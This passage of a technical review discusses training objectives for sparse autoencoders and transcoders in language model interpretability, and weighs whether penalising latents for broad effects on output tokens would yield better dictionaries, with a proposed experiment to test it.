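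For example, suppose one latent has an activation of 4 and its product |d_j · g| is 0.000001, while another has an activation of 1 and a product of 0.00005. An ordinary TopK SAE ranks the first higher. With β at 100,000, the value Olmo and colleagues used, the g-SAE scores them 4.4 and 6, so it ranks the second higher. Olmo and colleagues report average products of 0.00002–0.00003 for groups of latents in the trained g-SAE, so the gradient part of the score is typically two or three times as large as the activation part. Latents that aren't selected receive no training signal on that token, which over time should move the dictionary towards influential directions.

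Autoencoders are trained on downstream effects because equal reconstruction errors can affect the model very differently. When Olmo and colleagues added random vectors to GPT-2's activations, a vector's length was generally a poor predictor of the change in loss. A perturbation's effect could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. The gradient predicted the change much better, at least for small perturbations and in later layers.

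The main experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small and about 14 million training tokens. At the same number of active latents, g-SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK SAEs and changed the model's loss slightly less. They also had fewer dead latents, which never activate (34% against 43% for TopK at k = 32). In a blind test, three human raters found the latents of the two kinds of SAE similarly interpretable.

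Of the researchers working on these methods, Olmo and colleagues come closest to measuring localisation. For each latent, they listed the tokens with the highest direct logit weights, added the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at a fixed length, and measured how much probability the listed tokens gained and how much all other tokens gained. With g-SAE latents, the listed tokens gained on average more than five times as much probability as with TopK latents, and the other tokens gained less.

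This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rows are narrower. The experiment adds a latent's direction in arbitrary contexts, often with a large edit, whereas ablation removes it where it was active. The experiment also measures probabilities, which leave out most changes to unlikely tokens. The two results aren't independent either, because probabilities sum to 1. Once an edit is strong enough to replace most of the original prediction, any extra probability for the listed tokens has to come out of what other tokens would have gained.

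The effect was also not always very selective. For example, when Olmo and colleagues steered with each SAE's latent for "AI" at layer 5, tokens outside the latent's top ten gained a total probability of 0.73 with the g-SAE and 0.90 with the TopK SAE. If these totals count only increases, at least 73% of the added probability went to tokens outside the list even with the better latent. The distribution over latents also suggests a difference in strength. The most effective latents in the two SAEs looked quite similar, but the g-SAE had a higher average because fewer of its latents failed to affect their own tokens.

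A g-SAE selects the active latents at each position using the gradient g, which depends on the model's loss and therefore on the next token. Running the SAE on new text requires a backward pass to compute this gradient. An ablation on a g-SAE would have to keep the original selection of latents fixed.

### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction error altogether. They pass x̂ through the rest of the frozen language model and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones:

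loss = KL divergence between the two predictions + φ Σ z_j

Every training step runs the later layers forwards and backwards, and training took 2–3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

An SAE could learn to produce the right predictions by using later layers in ways that the original model doesn't. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which adds to the training loss the squared error between the original and altered residual streams, averaged over the later layers.

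They trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small, using 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. These three, for the residual stream before layer 6, have similar effects on the model's loss:

| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (ordinary) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL plus later-layer error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

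The end-to-end SAEs need at most about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs, and Braun and colleagues found similar advantages at layers 2 and 10. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice the training data didn't noticeably narrow the gap. By an automated score, the latents of the end-to-end version trained with the later-layer error were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones.

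The KL-only version did take unusual routes. Its altered residual stream was much further from the original at every later layer. Two training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different latents, so a localisation score for a KL-only SAE might reflect the training run more than it reflects GPT-2. Adding the later-layer error largely fixed both problems.

Nothing in the end-to-end training objective favours latents with more localised effects. The KL term depends on the latents only through x̂, the sum of their contributions, so any two sets of latents with the same sum get the same KL. Tables B and C above show an example in which one broad latent and three narrow ones have the same sum.

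The activation penalty then favours the broad latent. Suppose two narrow latents contribute perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4. With decoder directions of length 1, as in Braun and colleagues' SAEs, the penalty is proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent pointing along the sum gives the same prediction with a contribution of length 5, so its penalty is proportional to 5. One latent can replace the two only if they always occur together in the same proportions. The same reasoning applies to ordinary SAEs.

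Having fewer active latents could make each latent's effect more or less localised. When 27.5 active latents replace 69.4, each has to account for more of the prediction on average, perhaps by combining effects that an ordinary SAE would keep separate. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with a smaller k had broader effects, up to a point. But an end-to-end SAE doesn't have to use latents to represent parts of x that hardly influence the output, so its latents may be closer to the units that the model uses. Olmo and colleagues mention evidence that end-to-end latents have less influence on the output than standard ones, but that evidence concerns how strong the effects are rather than how localised they are.

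Braun and colleagues report the effects of whole reconstructions but don't measure how far individual latents' effects spread. This would be easy to measure because they released the three SAEs in the table, which are already matched on model, layer and overall damage to the loss. One could compute ablation sparsity for each SAE at the same positions.

### Jacobian SAEs

The Jacobian SAE does penalise a table of effects, though the table's columns are latents instead of tokens. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train two TopK SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP block and one on its output. They want each output latent to depend on few input latents, and each input latent to affect few output latents. They compare this to computer code, where a function with 5 arguments is much easier to understand than one with 32,000.

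Let s be the activations of the input SAE and t those of the output SAE. Decoding s, running the MLP and encoding the result gives t as a function of s. The Jacobian of this function has an entry for every pair of latents, giving the rate at which output latent i changes with input latent j. The loss is

loss = input reconstruction error + output reconstruction error + (λ/k²) × sum over i and j of |∂t_i/∂s_j|

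With 32,000 latents in each SAE and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full set of Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only k latents in each SAE are active for a given token, so at most k² entries per token can be non-zero. With k = 32, that is 1,024 entries per token, about a million times fewer than in the full Jacobian.

Farnik and colleagues also avoid backpropagation for these entries. For an MLP of the kind in GPT-2, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the block of the Jacobian for active latents is

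E W₂ S W₁ D

where D holds the decoder directions of the k active input latents, E holds the encoder weights of the k active output latents, and S is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each hidden neuron's activation function. Computing it takes three matrix multiplications and a few cheaper operations. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds very little to the cost of training two SAEs.

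On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. With λ at around 0.5, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores were very similar. Higher values of λ made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. The Jacobians were also sparser for trained models than for models with random weights, and the penalty had a larger relative effect on the trained ones. This is decent evidence that the sparsity reflects something the model learned, since a penalty that merely imposed sparsity should work about as well on random weights.

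A Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes, so fully ablating a latent might have a large effect even if its Jacobian entry is small. To check this, Farnik and colleagues lowered the activation of an input latent by 1, where the median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted. The gradient approximation therefore works very well across one MLP block, at least for edits of this size, but a typical ablation is larger.

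These latents may not have localised effects on the model's predictions, for three reasons. First, the penalty is on the sum of all the entries, and tables A, B and C above all have the same sum. An input latent could still affect all 32 active output latents as long as other input latents affected few. Second, the penalty covers only one block. Part of an input latent's effect bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, and later layers can spread out the effects of the MLP's output. If every latent affected just three latents in the next layer, and these never overlapped, then after ten layers one latent would affect 59,049 latents, more than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Third, Farnik and colleagues measured the sparsity of the Jacobian, not the changes in the logits.

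The method also can't easily be extended to tokens. The calculation takes little compute because only 32 output latents are active, but every token has a logit. The table for one position would have 32 × 50,257 entries, about 1,570 times as many as with output latents, and there is no short formula for the Jacobian of several transformer layers. Keeping only the 32 most likely tokens would make the table small again, but would ignore the thousands of small changes that make ablation sparsity so high.

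### Sparsely connected transcoders

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a wide layer of latents, few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output at that layer and each later one. This makes circuits easier to trace, because one latent can represent something that would otherwise be repeated at several layers.

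Latents in different layers then influence each other through the residual stream. If an earlier latent writes along d_j and a later latent reads along the encoder direction e_i, the strength of the direct connection is roughly the dot product

w_ij = e_i · d_j

which people call a virtual weight. With ordinary training, nearly all of these weights are non-zero, and many weak connections can add up to a large effect.

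Training sparsely connected transcoders removes most of their connections. Each virtual weight gets a mask that is either 0 or 1, and the loss includes a penalty on the number of 1s. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead (a straight-through estimator). Training also runs the transcoders without masks and penalises differences between the two modes. This is meant to stop the masked version from computing the answer differently from the unmasked one.

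The result is stricter than a Jacobian SAE because a removed connection is exactly zero, rather than small, on every input. A Jacobian SAE's latents can have different connections on each token.

The evidence so far is limited. In a preliminary experiment on Pythia-70M, allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error, as expected, and many of the latents and connections looked interpretable. But many latents died, reconstruction was poor, and even the sparser networks had around a hundred connections per latent. The experiment also didn't show that these connections were easier to understand than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders. Memory is another obstacle, because the number of masks grows with the square of the number of latents.

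The constraint mainly limits how many earlier latents each later latent depends on. One earlier latent can still connect to thousands of later ones, even if the average number of incoming connections is low. Splitting a concept across many latents can also add connections. A later latent that responds to animals might need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others, when a single "animal" latent would do. The method takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't restrict how a latent affects other positions by changing where the model attends. Nobody seems to have measured the effects of these latents on individual tokens.

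### Predicting the next layer's latents

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next. They start with a transcoder at every layer that predicts the next residual stream vector from 64 active latents. Then they reduce the number of active latents to 32 and retrain the layers one at a time, from the last to the first. The last layer has to match the model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence. Every other layer has to minimise

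loss = ‖predicted latents at the next layer − actual latents at the next layer‖²

To get the prediction, they decode the current latents into a vector and encode this vector with the next layer's transcoder, which stays fixed.

This loss has no penalty on spread, but Kaneko and colleagues do measure spread, and they measure it along rows. For each latent, they take the absolute values of its virtual weights to all the latents in the next layer and compute two scores from the previous sections, the share of the top five and the entropy-based effective number. They did this for eight methods on eight language models. These are some of the results for GPT-2 small, where each layer has 12,288 latents:

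| Method | Share of the top five next-layer latents | Effective number of next-layer latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 20.6% | 51 |
| TopK SAE | 24.5% | 39 |
| Transcoder | 26.8% | 35 |
| End-to-end SAE | 29.8% | 31 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 31.5% | 28 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 49.5% | 16 |

The ranking was much the same on the other seven models. A control with the same retraining schedule but an ordinary reconstruction target did much worse, so the improvement comes from predicting latents and not just from longer training. The table is also the only direct evidence that end-to-end SAEs have more concentrated effects, in any sense, than ordinary ones.

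However, all of these numbers are surprisingly low. If the ordinary SAE's top five weights make up 20.6% of the total, the other 12,283 must be about 640 times smaller on average. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.029, only about 35 times smaller than a perfect match. Superposition should leave background weights of roughly that size, and if all the weights were Gaussian, the effective number would be around 9,250. Trained directions aren't random, but it would be good for someone to reproduce these values before anyone relies on them.

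Kaneko and colleagues point out that the scores partly overlap with what they trained for, and treat ablations and steering as the main independent evidence. When they ablated the one, two, four or eight most active latents at a layer, the KL divergence from the original model's output increased by an average of 0.216 over the eight models for their method and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs. This shows that the most active latents have strong effects. They also compared steering at settings that changed the output distribution by equal amounts. Their method did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, which shows that more of the change was in the intended direction, such as towards positive sentiment. They note, however, that an equal KL doesn't guarantee an equally specific change.

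Neither result measures how many tokens a latent affects, but the runs that ablate only the most active latent already produce the logits needed to compute ablation sparsity for every method compared.

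## The case for and against localisation as a training objective

None of the methods above trains latents to affect few tokens, and nobody seems to have published a full argument for doing so. Olah and colleagues came closest in Anthropic's April 2024 updates, but their penalty applies to attributions. The case for a localisation penalty therefore has to combine claims from several papers with reasoning that appears in none of them.

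### Choosing between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well

Reconstruction alone doesn't determine the latents. Classical results guarantee a unique sparse solution when the decoder directions are close enough to perpendicular, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says language models are unlikely to meet this condition. In practice, two training runs often give different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the activations often differ even when the decoder directions recur.

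Limiting the number of active latents doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, but we would learn nothing from it. A localisation penalty would at least rule out this solution, because ablating the only active latent removes almost the whole residual stream vector and should disrupt predictions across the entire vocabulary.

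There is also a theoretical reason to look at effects. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), all proofs that the true directions can be recovered rely on explicit assumptions or on extra access to the system, such as the ability to query a function and see its output. Ablating a latent and running the rest of the model is this kind of access, and it provides information that the activations alone don't contain.

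Delisle and Tan have good evidence that a second constraint other than localisation can settle the choice. They used Gated SAEs, which decide which latents are active separately from how strongly. The usual penalty for these SAEs doesn't act directly on the strengths. In GPT-2, only 11% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another training run. A penalty on the strengths raised this to 98%. The unexplained share of the variance fell slightly, from 15.7% to 14.6%, and about three more latents were active per token.

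However, a localisation penalty could settle the same choice wrongly. Take the cancelling pair from earlier, where two latents jointly represent a signal a·v and their parts along another direction u cancel. Their activations sum to a/cos θ, which is lowest when θ is 0 and nothing cancels, so a penalty on strengths picks the sensible solution. Now suppose that a·v moves 5,000 of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens by 1 logit. With θ at 0, ablating either latent moves them all by 0.5, for an ablation sparsity of 10%. If u affects a single other token, and the cancelling parts are long enough to move it by 50 logits, the score falls to 3.5%. A localisation penalty would prefer this second pair, although the token that dominates each score has nothing to do with v. (At 10 logits instead of 50, the score is still 9.3%, so the problem mainly concerns very large activations.)

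A localisation penalty looks more useful against absorption. In the example from the LessWrong post *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, every elephant is an animal, so the activation penalty favours a merged latent on the word "elephant". A localisation penalty would favour separate latents, because the merged one affects tokens related to both concepts. The result depends on how heavily training weights each penalty.

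### Sparse computation and predictable interventions

The second argument is that if a model's computation is sparse, its real units should have few effects. Gao and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and ordinary latents do score far lower than residual stream channels. But a training penalty relies on the converse, that units with few effects are real. This doesn't follow, because one can split a real unit with many effects into pieces that each have few.

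The hypothesis also doesn't specify whether the effects should be few inside the model or in its logits. As we saw with Jacobian SAEs, computation inside the model can be sparse and still have broad effects on the logits.

The third argument is that narrow effects make interventions more predictable. This is convincing for a latent that represents one fact. But a copying latent's effect can be narrow in each context and still hard to predict, because it changes with the context. No study seems to have tested whether latents with narrower effects are better for steering.

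### A latent for French

Latents that control the language of a text should have broad effects, which fits badly with the strict form of the hypothesis. Suppose a latent for French moves 5,000 of the 50,257 entries at one position by the same amount. Its ablation sparsity would be about 10%, close to the average that Gao and colleagues measured.

Suppose a latent that represents French moves 5,000 of the 50,000 entries in a model's vocabulary, which gives it a localisation score of 10%, where lower is better. If it is split into 100 latents that each move 50 of those entries, each one scores 0.1%, but none of them represents French. Someone who wants to stop the model writing French then has to find all 100, and someone who reads the top tokens of one may label it "French kitchen words" or see no pattern.

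Training may not produce this split. If effects add up, the latents active on a French token must together still move all 5,000 entries, or the SAE has failed to reconstruct the French part of the vector. All 100 parts therefore have to be active at once, which k = 32 doesn't allow. An L1 penalty also discourages the split, because 100 perpendicular parts of equal length have a total length ten times that of the original vector. A strong localisation penalty might then lead to a worse result, in which the SAE leaves much of the French part in the reconstruction error, where no latent represents it.

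The form of the penalty matters too. Let N be a latent's effective number of affected tokens:

| Penalty on the active latents | One French latent | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of N | 5,000 | 50 |
| Sum of N | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sum of √N | 71 | 707 |

Averaging the score over latents strongly rewards the split, summing the scores gives the same result with or without it, and summing their square roots favours the single latent. So the French example is a decisive objection to averaging, which is how researchers report the score, but a weaker objection to localisation penalties in general. However, summing square roots also favours merging unrelated latents that always occur together.

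A defender could also argue that splitting the French latent into 100 parts loses nothing. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a general feature such as "blue" as a weighted sum of specialised ones such as "blue circle" and "blue square". If French is also just a sum of narrower variables, the 100 parts are the real units and the single latent only summarised them. Whether this is true depends on whether later layers respond to French as a whole or to each part separately, and the only way to test that is to intervene on the model.

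Gao and colleagues' evaluations can conflict. They give language identification as an example of a feature a good SAE should find, and they test for such features by checking how well any single latent predicts them. If much of French ended up in the reconstruction error, this test might reveal the loss while ablation sparsity improved. If French were instead split into 100 parts that were all active on all French text, each would predict French perfectly and the test would miss the split.

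### Latents that name output tokens

A localisation penalty on the logits rewards latents that promote a particular next token. The easiest way for a latent to score well is to write a vector that points towards one token's unembedding vector, but we can already read those directions from the unembedding matrix. An SAE full of such latents would show which token the model is about to predict but reveal little about how it computes that prediction.

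The single-token latents that Cho and colleagues studied give some idea of what such a dictionary might contain. Of these latents, 52% were for content nouns and only 4.6% for function words, and two thirds were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. Grammar and style are poorly represented among them. However, these latents arose without any localisation penalty, and matching one token's embedding doesn't guarantee a narrow effect.

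The penalty would suit late layers best, because their latents can act directly on the logits. An early latent might record that the subject of a sentence is plural, which later layers use to predict the verb form, resolve a pronoun and perhaps predict the topic of the next sentence. The latent's effect on the logits combines all these uses with any self-repair and rescaling along the way. The penalty would therefore count against an early latent for being useful to many later computations.

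### What happened with two other proxies

Once training optimises a localisation score, the score no longer serves as an independent check, because a good value shows only that the optimiser worked. Nobody has measured how badly this would affect ablation sparsity, but in two studies other plausible targets diverged from what researchers wanted.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with the wrong latents can have lower reconstruction error than one with the true features. They built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in a 100-dimensional space, with correlations between the features and an average of 11 active at once. An SAE limited to 11 active latents learned the features exactly, but one limited to five mixed correlated features together in every latent. This second SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built with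 the true features and also limited to five active latents.

Anyone comparing the two dictionaries by reconstruction error would therefore discard the correct one. More training wouldn't help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so some small changes to it lower the error.

The same result is also the best argument for using localisation. Suppose that each feature moves ten tokens by 1 logit. A correct latent then has an effective number of 10. A latent that also contains a tenth of each of 20 correlated features moves another 200 tokens by 0.1 logits, which raises its effective number to 75. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter, and a localisation penalty would discourage this kind of contamination. But in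 the toy model, allowing 11 active latents removes the contamination without any penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose ways to detect a wrong limit on active latents without ablations. One is to measure how similar the decoder directions are to one another, since this similarity was lowest at the correct limit in the toy model.

In the second study, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and try to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured utility by steering with the latents and having a language model judge whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

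The SAEs' rankings by interpretability score and by steering performance agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but there was no clear relationship at an L0 of 520 or 820.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its top token. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, out of a maximum of 2. They kept the best-performing subset for each SAE, which may inflate the gain. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering score and interpretability was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

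They conclude that SAEs may need training objectives that directly optimise control of the model. This supports training on effects, but does not specifically support training for narrow ones. Their selection rule measures a change in confidence, which a latent could produce by moving one logit or thousands. A localisation score might predict steering no better than an interpretability score does.

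### Weaker versions of the idea

One reply to these objections is to use a penalty so weak that it only breaks ties between dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error. This would reduce the damage to a French latent, since splitting it or leaving it out would raise the rest of the training loss by more than it lowered the penalty. But the toy experiments suggest that even slight pressure can do harm. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution, with a true average of 2 active features, a limit of 1.8 was enough to make it mix features. The harm may also persist after training removes the pressure. SAEs that started with too low a limit still had many wrong latents after the limit rose to the correct value, whereas those that started with too high a limit recovered. These results concern limits on activations, and a localisation penalty might behave differently.

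Another reply is to count affected latents in the next layer instead of tokens. A French latent that feeds only one French latent in the next layer would then count as having a narrow effect, even if the two eventually change 5,000 logits. This measure answers much of the French objection and suits early layers better. Compute is also less of an obstacle, and *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a similar penalty as practical for large language models.

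Jacobian SAEs leave out the part of a latent's effect that bypasses the MLP. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark on toy language models, extends the calculation to include it. But the score still depends on the next layer's dictionary. If training changes both dictionaries together, the connections between them can become sparse even if neither dictionary matches the model's own units. For example, both dictionaries might split French into the same 100 parts, with each part in the first affecting only its counterpart in the second.

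The safest option is to use localisation only for evaluation, as Gao and colleagues did. The score then remains an independent check, at least until people start choosing architectures and settings by it. Picking the best of 90 SAEs is also optimisation, though much weaker than gradient descent. But if we only evaluate with the score, we would never find out whether training on it can produce better latents than the ones we already have. On the present evidence, a score computed at the logits is better used for evaluation, and the next-layer version is the one worth testing properly as a training objective.

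### An experiment that could settle the question

A first stage that needs little compute could extend Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, where the true features are known. Each of the 50 features would have a known effect on an artificial vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, with 49 affecting ten tokens each and one "language" feature affecting 500. Researchers would then train SAEs with 150 latents, which leaves room for features to split, with and without a localisation penalty, at limits of 5, 11 and 18 active latents. Supporters would predict that the penalty improves recovery of the 49 narrow features at the wrong limits, while critics would predict that it makes the broad feature break up or disappear, even at the correct limit.

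The second stage needs a real model that knows French, such as Gemma-2-2B. It should compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs that have a penalty at the logits, on next-layer latents, or on activation strengths. The penalty on activation strengths would test whether any second constraint does as well. All the SAEs should have the same width, L0, training text and random seeds. The settings should include an L0 near 200, roughly where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs for this model did best at detecting known concepts.

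*MetaSAEs* (2026) is a good model for how to match penalised SAEs with ordinary ones. It penalised latents that other latents could jointly reconstruct, compared the results with ordinary SAEs at an L0 of 64, and checked whether dead latents or different activation rates could explain the improvement. Better reconstruction couldn't explain it, because reconstruction error was 9.3% higher with the penalty. A localisation penalty will probably raise the error too, so a test of it should include ordinary SAEs whose training is stopped early, when their error equals that of the penalised ones.

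The researchers should choose French as the broad concept before training anything, and measure how broadly it affects the model's predictions. One way is to average the residual stream over French texts and over their English translations, then remove the direction given by the difference between the two averages. If this changes the predictions for 10% of the vocabulary, a French latent that changes them for only 0.1% leaves out most of the concept.

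Researchers also need to check that a supposed French latent responds to the language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that script had the largest influence on latents, followed by wording, then language, then meaning. The controls should therefore include Spanish, which uses nearly the same letters, and reworded French. Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, would make a useful second test.

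None of the final tests should use the score that training optimised:

- **Prediction.** List the tokens that each latent affects in one set of texts, then check how much of its effect falls on those tokens in new texts. Copying latents need a rule in place of a fixed list.
- **Side effects.** Use RAVEL to change one attribute of a city, and measure how well the others survive.
- **Repeatability.** Match latents between seeds and compare their effects at shared positions, since Noël found that each SAE's own strongest positions often differ.
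- **French.** Find the best single latent for recognising French, and count how many latents one must ablate to get 90% of the effect of removing the French direction. The recognition test should use every token, because *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found that many latents with real effects are never active at the final one.

The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as success. A reasonable rule is that the penalised SAEs must do better than ordinary SAEs on prediction and side effects for narrow concepts in every seed, without needing more latents for French. If ablation sparsity improves but none of these results do, the penalty has only improved the SAE's score. If results improve for narrow concepts but French is split across more latents, the penalty could still be useful for removing individual facts, but not for finding the variables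 the model uses.
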